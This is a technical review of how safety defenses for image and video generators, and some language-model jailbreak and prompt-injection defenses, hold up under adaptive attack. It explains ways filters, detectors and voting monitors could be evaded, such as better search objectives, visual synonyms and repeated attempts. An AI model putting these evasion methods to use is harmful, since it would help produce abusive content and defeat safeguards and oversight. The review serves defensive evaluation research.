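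$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x)\big)$$

Averaging the gradient over $k$ random draws is called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). The random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For example, if the true gradient for one pixel is 1 and individual draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 4, a single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time. The average of 20 draws has the wrong sign 13% of the time, and the average of 100 draws less than 1%. With too few draws, the attack often moves in the wrong direction, and the defense looks stronger than it is.

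This problem affected the re-evaluations too. *ADBM* (2024) criticizes follow-up work on DiffPure for using too few attack iterations or too few noise draws. Its own attack on a faster version with five denoising steps left it with 42% to 49% accuracy, depending on how much noise the defense added. The settings that resisted attack better were less accurate on ordinary pictures. Newer defense papers usually state how many noise draws they averaged; *NADD* (2026), for instance, uses 20.

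DiffBreak, a different kind of attack, does even more damage. It makes smooth, large-scale changes to a picture and limits them by how visible they are, not by a fixed amount per pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy in a test on 64 pictures, repeated three times. This result doesn't contradict the figures around 46%, because those attackers were allowed a different kind of change, but it does show that those figures apply only to that kind of change.

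Researchers can also check whether their own attack has run long enough. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that view web pages as images, using exact gradients through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points for one purifier but by 15 for another, so the main attack had stopped too early for the second. A further check raised the limit on pixel changes to 128 out of 255, enough to turn any page almost uniformly gray. Accuracy on ten pages was still 30% and 35% for the two purifiers. An agent could only guess from a gray page, so either it guessed well or the attack had still not found the most damaging changes.

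An attack on a guarded image generator must work through the same long chain of denoising steps and randomness, and it must also produce real text. Designers who attack their own generator therefore have even more ways to get the attack wrong without noticing.

### SafeGuider

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer security conference CCS, is a defense built on a single vector in the text embedding. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the marker's vector gathers information from the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues found that the vectors of harmless prompts and attack prompts form separate clusters. They trained a small three-layer network on about 16,000 examples to give each vector a safety score between 0 and 1.

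A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the image model. For any other prompt, SafeGuider searches for words to delete until the score reaches at least 0.8, while keeping the end marker's vector reasonably similar to the original. It then generates an image from the remaining words instead of refusing the request.

The adaptive test assumed an attacker with the model's weights and full knowledge of the defense. Qi and colleagues started from attack prompts released with Prompting4Debugging. SafeGuider reduced the share of prompts that produced nudity from 87.22% to 0.46%, counting only prompts that also passed its recognizer in the second figure. The published percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so 0.46% is one prompt.

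Adding extra end markers to the prompts made no difference. The main attack adapted MMA-Diffusion, which searches for prompts with gradients, and combined two goals:

$$L=(1-\delta)\,L_{\text{harm}}+\delta\,L_{\text{evade}}$$

The first term makes the prompt produce explicit content, the second raises its safety score, and $\delta$ sets the balance between them. The success rate is the share of prompts that pass the recognizer multiplied by the share of those that produce nudity. With $\delta=0$, the rate stayed at 0.46%. With $\delta=1$, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of these produced nudity, for an overall rate of 0.98%. The highest rate was 1.84%, or four prompts, at $\delta=0.5$.

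Qi and colleagues conclude that the attacker's two goals conflict, because a prompt has to lose its harmful meaning to get past the recognizer. But the result at $\delta=1$ suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the attack's search was inadequate. In that setting, the attack only had to raise the safety score, without preserving any harmful content. Almost any ordinary sentence would have worked, since SafeGuider passes more than 99% of harmless captions. A competent search with enough freedom to change the prompt should have succeeded nearly every time, yet this one failed on more than 92% of the prompts. It may have been able to change only part of each prompt, or it may have searched poorly. Either way, because it failed at this easier task, its results are weak evidence about whether an attack can achieve both goals.

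The evidence for a conflict comes from the few prompts that passed, about 16 of 218 at $\delta=1$. Qi and colleagues don't report the number of search steps or restarts, or how the newly optimized prompts performed on the undefended model. The 87.22% is evidence only that the starting prompts worked there.

The success rate also leaves out some harmful images, because it counts only prompts that pass the recognizer. SafeGuider generates images from flagged prompts too, after deleting words from them. In a separate experiment on attack prompts from the same source, it removed 82.57% of the explicit content that NudeNet detected. The adaptive test would not have counted the remaining 17.43% as a success for the attacker.

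Outside tests that judged the images found higher rates, even with static prompts. *AEGIS* reports that 22% of its Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity succeeded against SafeGuider, whereas Qi and colleagues had reported 0.01%. Part of the gap arises because *AEGIS* counts an image as unsafe even if NudeNet finds only exposed feet, armpits or a belly. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a different image classifier and found that 11.44% of SafeGuider's images for ordinary sexual prompts were unsafe.

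A stronger attack might start from another experiment in *SafeGuider*. Qi and colleagues replaced the end marker's vector in a malicious prompt's embedding with one from a harmless prompt, and the altered embedding got past the recognizer. They dismissed the result because no typed text corresponds to that embedding, which is a fair objection for a hosted service. But the recognizer checks only one of the 77 vectors that the image model uses, so a thorough test would have to look for real prompts that pass the recognizer and still produce unsafe images.

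### PromptSafe

PromptSafe adds trained vectors to the front of the user's text embedding. To train them, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 572 unsafe prompts into safe ones with a similar meaning. They then adjusted a vector $v^*$ until an unsafe prompt with the vector in front produced roughly the same noise prediction as its safe rewrite. They trained one vector each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content.

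A second network, the gate, estimates the prompt's toxicity $\gamma$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The system inserts $\gamma v^*$, so a harmless prompt gets almost no correction. On ordinary prompts from the four categories, PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe images from 38.19% to 2.36%.

Jing and colleagues ran two white-box attacks on their defense and reported the share of images that an automatic classifier judged unsafe. Before the attacks, the configuration they tested produced 6.25% unsafe images, compared with 2.36% in the main result. The attacks raised the share to 9.13% and 11.00%.

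The 9.13% figure comes from an attack that disturbs the model's noise predictions while the developers are training the defensive vector. Someone who types prompts into a finished image service can't do this, so the figure measures whether sabotage during training would weaken the defense, not whether a user can get around it.

The 11.00% comes from an attack on the gate, which is closer to what a user might attempt. The attack slightly changes the summary vector that the gate receives, so that the gate misclassifies the prompt. The gate's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%. Its average toxicity estimate for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59, so the defense still acted at about 60% of full strength on average.

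If the attacker brought $\gamma$ to 0, the added vector would vanish and the model would produce roughly what it does undefended, which was 72.64% unsafe images for the sexual prompts. Jing and colleagues don't report how many gradient iterations they gave this attack. Its objective rewarded only errors by the gate, including mistaking harmless prompts for toxic ones, and did not reward harmful images.

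As in SafeGuider's swapped-vector test, this attack changes an embedding directly, so a user would still need to find text with the same effect. The result could therefore overstate what a user can do with this method, but it could also understate what a determined attacker can achieve with a better search. The net error can't be calculated.

Jing and colleagues also tested 200 prompts made with two existing attacks, CogMorph and RT-Attack, this time reporting results without the defense as well. PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe images from 13.75% to 1.25% for CogMorph and from 8.40% to 0.42% for RT-Attack. The relative reductions are large, but the prompts were hardly a challenge, since few produced unsafe images even without the defense. MMA-Diffusion prompts produced unsafe images 88.0% of the time without PromptSafe and 1.5% of the time with it, which is stronger evidence, though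 still only against a static attack set.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS*, published in July 2026, acts inside the denoising network. Each attention layer has several *heads*, which gather information separately before the layer combines their outputs. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the signal that distinguished unsafe generations from harmless ones. The method changes the output of only a small selection of heads.

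For each selected head, it computes a reference vector $a$ from a plain description of the unwanted content. During generation it compares the head's output $v$ with $a$ and pushes $v$ away:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\alpha\,\omega\,\|v\|\,\frac{a}{\|a\|},\qquad \omega=\min\!\Big(1,\max\big(0,\tfrac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\big)\Big)$$

$\omega$ is meant to adjust the push to the similarity between the two vectors, but with the nudity settings, $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=0.01$, it works almost like a switch. A cosine of zero or below turns the push off. A cosine of 0.01, where the vectors are still nearly at right angles, is enough for the full push, which is six times as long as the head's own output.

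The adaptive attacker had full access to the model and the defense and could optimize a few soft tokens at the end of the prompt. The optimization aimed to lower the selected heads' activity along the reference directions while keeping the prompt's embedding close to that of the original unsafe prompt. Putting more weight on the first goal easily lowered the activity, but the prompt then drifted far from the original. The share of unsafe images stayed near zero throughout.

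*AEGIS* concludes that an attacker can avoid the targeted heads without getting the harmful content back. But it is doubtful that the attacker avoided them, because the gate acts like a switch, and the defense pushes equally hard at any cosine above 0.01. A search that reduced a head's cosine from 0.30 to 0.03 would greatly improve the evasion score without weakening the push on that head. The paper reports the falling loss but not how many of the selected heads switched off.

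The attack also favored prompts whose text embeddings were close to the original prompt's, which is a poor proxy for harmful content. The central finding of *AEGIS* is that prompts with very different embeddings can produce similar images. For instance, a phrase about red paint can produce what looks like blood. *AEGIS* calls such an innocent-looking prompt a *visual synonym* and considers this kind the most dangerous, but the search penalized these prompts because their embeddings were far from the original. No part of the search objective measured the image itself.

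The paper reports only images generated with AEGIS on. It would have been easy to run the same optimized prompts with AEGIS off, which would show whether the defense made the images harmless or the attack had already removed the harmful content itself and so never tested the defense. The paper also doesn't say how many steps the search took or how many prompts were attacked.

The near-zero result also doesn't extend to every model. *AEGIS* mainly tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, where static prompts for nudity succeeded no more than 9% of the time. On the newer FLUX.1, with the defense on and its heads reselected for that model, 47.76% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 39.70% of the visual synonyms still produced images that NudeNet flagged. An adaptive attacker would therefore start from a higher success rate on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

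### Do evasion and harm conflict?

The argument from conflicting goals is partly right. A useful filter blocks more harmful prompts than harmless ones, so making a prompt more explicit usually makes it easier to catch. This makes the attacker's task harder, but the attacker needs only one prompt that meets both goals, passing the filter and still producing a harmful picture.

The visual synonyms are examples of such prompts. *AEGIS* found that 37% of them produced images flagged for nudity with SafeGuider, compared with 98% without a defense. Some of those flags were probably for bare arms or feet. For violence, the rates were 11% with SafeGuider and 65% without. These prompts are deliberately worded to be harmless, and nobody had optimized them against SafeGuider. The rates with SafeGuider should have been much closer to zero if harmless wording and harmful pictures were as incompatible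 as Qi and colleagues suggest.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is another counterexample. The attack that included the checker in its objective had the same two conflicting goals and still succeeded about 70% of the time.

The way the attacks on SafeGuider and AEGIS combined their goals can also create the appearance of a conflict. Both used a weighted sum. Take three imaginary prompts, with harmfulness and safety both scored from 0 to 1:

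| Prompt | Harmfulness | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.99 |

If a picture counts as harmful when its harmfulness is at least 0.5 and the filter passes anything with safety above 0.5, only B succeeds. A search that maximizes $(1-\delta)\times\text{harmfulness}+\delta\times\text{safety}$ never chooses B at any value of $\delta$, because it prefers A to B whenever $\delta$ is below about 0.53 and C to B whenever $\delta$ is above about 0.48. Someone looking at the results would see only harmful prompts that the filter catches and harmless prompts that pass, and might conclude that no harmful prompt can get past the filter.

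The sum is a flawed objective because it keeps rewarding a higher safety score after the prompt has passed the filter, even though an attacker gains nothing by raising the score from 0.51 to 0.99. A better search would maximize harmfulness among prompts that pass. The published trade-off isn't enough to determine whether this search would break SafeGuider. It might not, because real search methods don't find the exact maximum and real prompts may not be arranged like the three in the example.

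For SafeGuider, the failure at $\delta=1$ makes a weak attack the better explanation. For AEGIS, the evidence fits both explanations because the control that would distinguish them is missing. Jing and colleagues don't argue that the goals conflict, and they acknowledge that both attacks weakened PromptSafe. Their 11.00% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with this kind of access can achieve.

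### Twelve defenses for language models

Research on language models provides a larger body of evidence on what happens when outsiders repeat such tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to produce forbidden content, and others to stop *prompt injections*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, also led the 2020 study that circumvented 13 image-classifier defenses.

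They used four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes, and manual attacks by people. For each defense they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they set no tight limit on computing time. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, while the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

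| Approach | Defense | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
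| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the model's behavior | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden test of the model's behavior | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

On a static set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

Data Sentinel is the closest parallel to the three image defenses because its designers tested it against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. They had also trained it to anticipate such attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case with inputs that redefined the task in ways the detector didn't flag as an attack.

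MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task and looks for suspicious actions that occur in both runs. An attack designed without knowledge of this defense succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search soon found inputs that made the model behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

An injected instruction has to look harmless to the detector and still make the model do something harmful, which is the conflict between goals that Qi and colleagues describe. The attacks did both more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors. Nasr and colleagues gave the search the detector's confidence score after each attempt, so the search could find wordings that looked harmless and still worked.

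The researchers picked these twelve defenses as well-known examples of different techniques, not at random, and used different benchmarks for different defenses, so averaging the attack success rates wouldn't give the probability that the next defense will fail. The results do show that a defense can have a near-zero attack success rate in its original paper and still fail almost completely later, even when the original tests included some adaptive attacks.

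### How far this applies to image generators

PromptSafe puts optimized vectors in front of the prompt, much as RPO adds optimized text. SafeGuider's recognizer is a small classifier like the four detectors, and using it for image generation doesn't make it harder to fool.

Many of the successful attacks on language models, however, wouldn't work on an image generator because they rely on persuasion. The attacker pretends to be the system's operator, or presents the harmful task as a step that the user's request requires. A language model can act on such a message, but Stable Diffusion's text encoder only turns it into vectors, and the image model would probably draw something related to the words. An attacker has to exploit associations between text and pictures instead, so there is no reason to expect the same success rates.

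The search methods carry over to image models better than the attacks they found. They need only a way to propose prompts and a way to score each result. AutoPrompt already works this way and was effective against Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting. Each attempt takes longer with images because the attacker has to generate a picture to score it. SafeGuider needed 77 seconds per prompt on its designers' hardware, so 1,000 attempts would take about 21 hours in sequence, or an afternoon on several GPUs.

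Gradient attacks may work better on image generators than on language models. Nasr and colleagues found these attacks unreliable for text and generally recommend methods that work directly on the words. With an image generator, the undefended model's noise predictions give the attacker a detailed target at every denoising step. Prompting4Debugging used this target, but the attacks on PromptSafe's gate and on AEGIS did not. The search must still end in real tokens, and the defense can interfere with it, as Safe Latent Diffusion did with Prompting4Debugging.

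The adaptive tests of the three image defenses did not include human attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every scenario. People may be at least as useful against image generators, because they can think of visual synonyms such as red paint from knowing what things look like, without knowing anything about gradients.

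## Latent Variable Defense and the early detection of unsafe video

Latent Variable Defense (LVD), the latent classifier from *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, checks a video for unsafe content during sampling. It doesn't change the prompt, the guidance or the weights, so an attacker only has to get past a set of classifiers.

### Fifty detectors and a vote

At every denoising step, LVD decodes the current forecast of the clean latent into frames and passes them to a detector built on VideoMAE, a pretrained video-recognition network. Each of the 50 steps has its own detector because early forecasts look very different from late ones. Each detector outputs 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.

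The operator chooses how many of the first steps to monitor, $\eta$, and a voting threshold, $\lambda$. If $s_j$ is the vote at step $j$, LVD blocks the video when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\eta}s_j\ \ge\ \lambda\,\eta$$

With $\eta=5$ and $\lambda=0.6$, LVD blocks a video if at least three of the five detectors vote "unsafe". Suppose the detectors give a video scores of 0.91, 0.48, 0.77, 0.64 and 0.45, and each votes "unsafe" above 0.5. The first, third and fourth vote "unsafe", so LVD blocks the video. It would release the video at $\lambda=1$, which requires all five votes, and block it at $\lambda=0.3$, which requires two. The count ignores how confident each detector is, so an attacker could get this video released at $\lambda=0.6$ by lowering only the fourth score, from 0.64 to 0.49.

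The paper also describes a faster version, which stops as soon as the share of unsafe votes so far reaches $\lambda$. One vote out of one is 100%, so this version would stop any video that the first detector flags, including the one in the example, whatever the value of $\lambda$. On one of the tested models, the first detector wrongly flags 32% of harmless videos, so the paper's best results can't come from this version. An operator who wants the same decisions as the full count can stop once the number of unsafe votes reaches $\lambda\eta$. With 20 monitored steps and $\lambda=0.6$, that happens at step 12 at the earliest.

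### The videos and the results

To get training data, the researchers ran prompts from the message board 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica through MagicTime, an open video model. They kept 2,112 of the 5,607 resulting videos and recruited 600 people online to label them. The 403 people who passed an attention check each judged 30 videos. Their answers identified 937 videos as unsafe. Of these, 590 were distorted or weird, 579 terrifying, 445 pornographic, 204 violent or bloody and 39 political, with many videos in more than one category. Many services would have no reason to block the largest category, distorted or weird videos.

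The researchers themselves labeled the videos from two other open models, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter. All three models build on Stable Diffusion. The researchers trained 250 detectors for each model, 50 per category.

The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of harmless and unsafe videos, at the best of three voting thresholds in each case. A full MagicTime run takes about 85 seconds.

| Steps monitored | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter | Time on MagicTime |
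|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 85% | 72% | – |
| 3 | 90% | 91% | 84% | 5 s |
| 5 | 91% | 91% | 84% | 8 s |
| 10 | 92% | 90% | 83% | 17 s |
| 20 | 99% | 92% | 91% | 34 s |

With 20 steps and $\lambda=0.6$, LVD caught 99% of unsafe MagicTime videos and released 98% of harmless ones. The 99% is slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the threshold on the same videos they used to measure accuracy. The even split between harmless and unsafe videos also makes false alarms look less important than they would be on a real service. If one request in 100 were unsafe, LVD would block 99 unsafe videos and 198 harmless ones out of 10,000 requests. On VideoCrafter, where it caught 94% of unsafe videos and released 87% of harmless ones, it would block 94 unsafe videos and 1,287 harmless ones.

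LVD did much better than an output classifier the researchers trained for comparison, which let through only 56% of harmless MagicTime videos. The gap is probably due to poor calibration of the output classifier rather than an advantage of early detection, because a finished video contains more information than an early forecast of it.

### What stopping early saves

*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* claims a tenfold saving in computing time, but this applies to the five-step setting, which is 91% accurate. The 99% accurate setting takes 34 seconds instead of 85, a saving of 60%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the times given in the 2024 preprint for 3 to 20 steps are almost exactly proportional to the number of steps. They therefore seem to leave out the time needed to decode the forecasts and run the detectors.

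Decoding can be slow for video. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that decoding one intermediate latent of CogVideoX-5B takes about four seconds on an A100 GPU, roughly as long as a denoising step. At that ratio, decoding 20 forecasts would take as long as 20 extra steps, so blocking an unsafe video at step 20 would save about 20% of the generation time, and every harmless video would take about 40% longer. The five-step setting would still save about 80%. The three models used to test LVD may have faster decoders.

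The same paper gives some support for judging videos early in generation on newer models, though its method is meant to predict poor quality rather than unsafe content. It finds that, within about the first 10 of 50 steps, scores for decoded intermediate latents reliably predict the quality of the final video. The method also works on Wan 2.1.

### Prompts made for other filters

The claim that LVD is robust is based on a test with SneakyPrompt prompts. The researchers ran these prompts through the three video models and discarded the harmless videos. With 20 steps and $\lambda=0.6$, LVD's accuracy was 99% on MagicTime, 97% on AnimateDiff and 96% on VideoCrafter.

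For AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, this is five points higher than on ordinary prompts. An attack can't make a detector better, so the two kinds of video have to be looked at separately:

| Model | Unsafe videos caught, ordinary prompts | Unsafe videos caught, SneakyPrompt | Harmless videos released, ordinary test | Harmless videos released, SneakyPrompt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
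| AnimateDiff | 95% | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| VideoCrafter | 94% | 92% | 87% | 100% |

The gain comes entirely from the harmless videos, which were apparently easier to recognize in the second test. LVD detected slightly fewer of the unsafe ones.

The version of the paper published at the security conference NDSS in 2025 reports results for four of SneakyPrompt's search methods. LVD's accuracy was 96% to 99% on prompts found with reinforcement learning and 91% to 94% on prompts from three simpler searches. Accuracy was highest against reinforcement learning, the most sophisticated method, whereas one would expect it to be lowest there if the searches had been aimed at LVD.

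These results are evidence of *transfer resistance*, meaning that prompts tuned against one system don't also defeat another. LVD should have this resistance because SneakyPrompt disguises the wording of a request, and LVD doesn't read the prompt. The resulting videos are still explicit, and LVD was trained on explicit videos. Changing the model should also weaken the prompts, given the fragility that Park and colleagues observed.

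The paper's threat model includes users who optimize their prompts and can see the model's outputs but not its internal values. These users get feedback from LVD because they learn after every attempt whether it released the video. Even without optimizing their prompts, they could succeed by trying repeatedly. LVD missed 8% of the unsafe VideoCrafter videos made with SneakyPrompt. If each new attempt had an independent 8% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 81% of the time. An attacker could also keep the prompts that got through and vary them.

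Early stopping helps this attacker because a refused attempt on MagicTime ends after at most 34 seconds instead of 85. If the service refuses immediately, the response time may also reveal how early the detectors flagged the video.

Early detection makes it easier for an attacker with the model weights to compute the gradients needed to evade LVD, because those gradients must pass through only the monitored steps, which may be as few as three, instead of the full sampling chain. LVD also assumes a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness.

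A feedback test would not have required a new tool, because SneakyPrompt can query a defended system directly. *AEIOU* (2024) reports such a test on a detector that works inside the text encoder. SneakyPrompt attacked the defended system with 100 explicit prompts and produced no unsafe images. *AEIOU* attributes this to SneakyPrompt replacing only a few words, which leaves the prompt's overall meaning intact. This is also a reason to doubt the test, since an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

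### A change of input

The researchers also tested LVD on image-to-video generation, in which the user supplies a picture for the model to animate. They gave AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter 200 unsafe pictures and kept 180 unsafe videos from each model. They used the same model weights as before and did not retrain the detectors. The table shows the share of unsafe videos that LVD caught with 20 monitored steps.

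| Votes needed to block | AnimateDiff, from text | AnimateDiff, from images | VideoCrafter, from text | VideoCrafter, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 ($\lambda=1$) | 74% | 21% | 66% | 58% |
| 12 of 20 ($\lambda=0.6$) | 95% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| 6 of 20 ($\lambda=0.3$) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

The strictest rule flags a video only if every detector votes "unsafe". Under this rule, detection on AnimateDiff fell from 74% for unsafe videos made from text to 21% for those made from images, although nobody was trying to fool the detectors. Monitoring more steps lowered detection of these image-based videos from 61% with three detectors to 21% with 20, because every added detector is another chance for a "safe" vote.

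The 12-vote rule did much better, but the share of unsafe AnimateDiff videos that it missed rose from 5% to 13%. The paper reports a detection rate of over 95% for this rule, but this is true only for VideoCrafter. The six-vote rule caught nearly all unsafe videos, but in the text-to-video test it also blocked 41% of harmless AnimateDiff videos. The researchers did not measure false alarms on harmless image-to-video requests.

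A smaller change, adding a famous person's name to pornographic prompts, also affected the detectors. Across the five names the researchers tested, detection on MagicTime ranged from 78% to 98%. Neither change was chosen to evade detection, so these results probably understate what an attacker could achieve by searching for the change that lowers detection most.

### What the vote adds

Combining detectors mainly reduces false alarms. On MagicTime, replacing one detector with a 12-vote rule over 20 steps raised the share of harmless videos released from 68% to 98% and the share of unsafe videos caught from 95% to 99%. On VideoCrafter, the share of harmless videos released rose from 54% to 87%, and the share of unsafe videos caught rose from 89% to 94%. On AnimateDiff, LVD released more harmless videos (88% instead of 73%) but caught slightly fewer unsafe ones (95% instead of 98%).

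In theory, a vote can also make detection much more reliable. If 20 detectors each caught an unsafe video 80% of the time and their errors were independent, at least 12 would vote correctly 99% of the time. But LVD's detectors judge forecasts of the same video and share an architecture and a source of training data. According to the preprint, the accuracy of VideoCrafter's detectors is about 80% at the first step, then soon rises to around 95% and stays there. If each caught 95% of unsafe videos independently, all 20 would agree on only 36% of them. They actually agreed on 66%, which suggests they tend to miss the same videos.

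To pass the 12-vote rule, an attacker has to make nine of the 20 detectors vote "safe". One prompt could get past all of them if they share a weakness, such as a kind of harmful video that was missing from the training data. An attack would be hard if each detector had different weaknesses. Voting also can't catch anything that appears only after the last monitored step.

An output classifier can cover those later steps. Combining LVD over ten steps with the researchers' output classifier raised the share of unsafe MagicTime videos caught from 84% to 93%, but lowered the share of harmless videos released from 99% to 96%. The model has to finish generating any video that LVD releases, so the second check adds little computation. The researchers didn't test this combination against an attacker either.

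### Latent classifiers since 2025

Most later latent classifiers are for images, and their inputs vary. The detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), for example, uses the activations that the network already computes with and without the prompt for classifier-free guidance. No one appears to have published an attack optimized against a latent classifier for video, and the main adversarial tests of the image detectors used prompts from existing attacks.

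*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that classifies the noise Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at an early step. The detector was 94% accurate on prompts from five existing attack methods and 91% accurate on ordinary unsafe prompts. As with LVD, the attack prompts were no harder to classify than ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues explain that disguised and plainly worded prompts lead to similar predicted noise. That is a good reason to expect the detector to resist attacks on the wording of a prompt, but an attacker who knew about it would look for disguised prompts that lead to different predicted noise.

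Wukong, a detector that runs at the tenth denoising step, did worse on reused prompts. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) reports the probability that the detector scores a random unsafe image higher than a random safe one. This was 95% on the paper's own test set, 92% on Ring-A-Bell prompts, 88% on SneakyPrompt prompts and 83% on MMA-Diffusion prompts. The probability of ranking a pair wrongly therefore more than tripled, from 5% to 17%, even though none of the attacks was aimed at Wukong. The paper calls the decline in performance minimal.

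They also tested the AEIOU detector on SneakyPrompt prompts, where it scored 40%, worse than guessing. In the detector's own feedback test, SneakyPrompt had a success rate of zero against AEIOU. The two tests used different measures and prompt sets, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the feedback test did not settle how robust AEIOU is.

*FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) turns early latents into rough images with a linear decoder, which avoids most of the computation needed for full decoding. It blocks an image if its score at any selected step is too high. An attacker therefore has to lower the score at every selected step, whereas an attack on a majority vote can succeed even if some detectors flag the output. However, a single false alarm is enough to block a harmless image. The main experiments tested FlowGuard on image generators it was not trained on, but did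 not include adversarial prompts. It missed 34% of unsafe images from one of these generators, Stable Diffusion XL.

*InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, combines a prompt classifier, a projection of the text embedding and a latent classifier. The whole system reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five recent image models. A vision-language model wrote the test prompts from real pictures, with no adversarial search. The paper also gives evidence that old attack prompts are less effective on newer models. On the five models without defenses, MMA-Diffusion prompts produced pornographic images only 1% to 26% of the time, compared with 31% to 77% for InGuard's own pornographic prompts. A detector tested on the older prompts with a current model would therefore have few unsafe images to detect.

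## Steering and attention defenses for video models

Latent Variable Defense can only block a video or let it through. Two defenses from 2026 instead change the denoising network's internal activations, so that a harmful request still produces a video, ideally a harmless one. REINS adds a fixed vector at one layer, and SafeCA reduces the influence of prompt words that receive unusually high attention. Both did well on existing jailbreak prompts, but neither paper reports an attack optimized against its defense.

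### How REINS finds and applies its direction

Kundu and colleagues find the safety direction using 500 videos generated from prompts likely to produce unsafe content, with labels from a classifier they trained. For each video, they average a layer's activations over all positions in all frames and over the first half of the denoising steps to get a single vector $r$.

Supervised principal component analysis then gives the direction. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the answer is simple. For a unit vector $u$, the method maximizes a quantity proportional to

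$$\big(u\cdot(\bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}})\big)^2$$

This is largest when $u$ points from the average unsafe vector to the average safe one, so the safety direction is

$$\delta=\frac{\bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}\|}$$

The appendix of the REINS paper describes a more elaborate version of the method, which uses a separate direction for each denoising step and combines six components into one vector. A safe-or-unsafe label yields only one component, so this version must also use the classifier's scores for separate kinds of harm. Anyone re-testing REINS would need to know which version produced the published results.

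Activations at deeper layers separate safe videos from unsafe ones more clearly, but steering works best about halfway through the network. After a change at a late layer, too little computation remains to produce a coherent video. When steering was applied at the latest layers, every video counted as safe because generation had collapsed, so even a perfect safety rate is not evidence that steering works unless the videos themselves are also checked.

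At the chosen layer, REINS adds $\lambda\delta$ to the activation vector at every position in every frame. It then rescales each channel (one entry of the vector, taken across all positions) to its original overall size, which prevents color shifts. Suppose a channel has the values 1 and −1 at two positions and REINS adds 2 to each. The values become 3 and 1, and rescaling reduces them to about 1.34 and 0.45. The channel's average rises from 0 to 0.89, and the difference between the two positions shrinks from 2 to 0.89. If REINS added 20 instead, the final values would be about 1.05 and 0.95.

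Rescaling therefore limits how far REINS can move a channel, and a very strong push makes the channel nearly uniform across the video. This may be one reason the strength $\lambda$ needs careful tuning. It ranges from 5 for Wan2.1-1.3B to 410 for the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B.

REINS adds a vector that doesn't depend on the prompt. As with a negative prompt, an input that moves the activations further in the unsafe direction might cancel its effect. REINS also has no thresholds or randomness, so it would do little to obstruct an attacker who computed gradients through the defended model.

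### Results on ordinary unsafe prompts

Kundu and colleagues tested nine video models on prompts from two collections of unsafe material, SafeSora and SafeWatch-Bench. The table shows the share of videos that their classifier labeled safe. The last column shows the share of SafeSora comparisons in which an automatic scorer rated the steered video's picture quality higher, so 50% means no difference.

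| Model | SafeSora, no defense | SafeSora, REINS | SafeWatch-Bench, no defense | SafeWatch-Bench, REINS | Steered video preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 45% | 60% | 30% | 39% | 54.0% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 52% | 72% | 24% | 44% | 51.5% |
| LTX-Video | 75% | 99% | 46% | 74% | 62.5% |
| LTX-Video, from images | 50% | 77% | 6% | 58% | 12.0% |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, from images | 44% | 65% | 3% | 18% | 13.0% |
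| Average of all nine | 51% | 74% | 25% | 46% | 38.9% |

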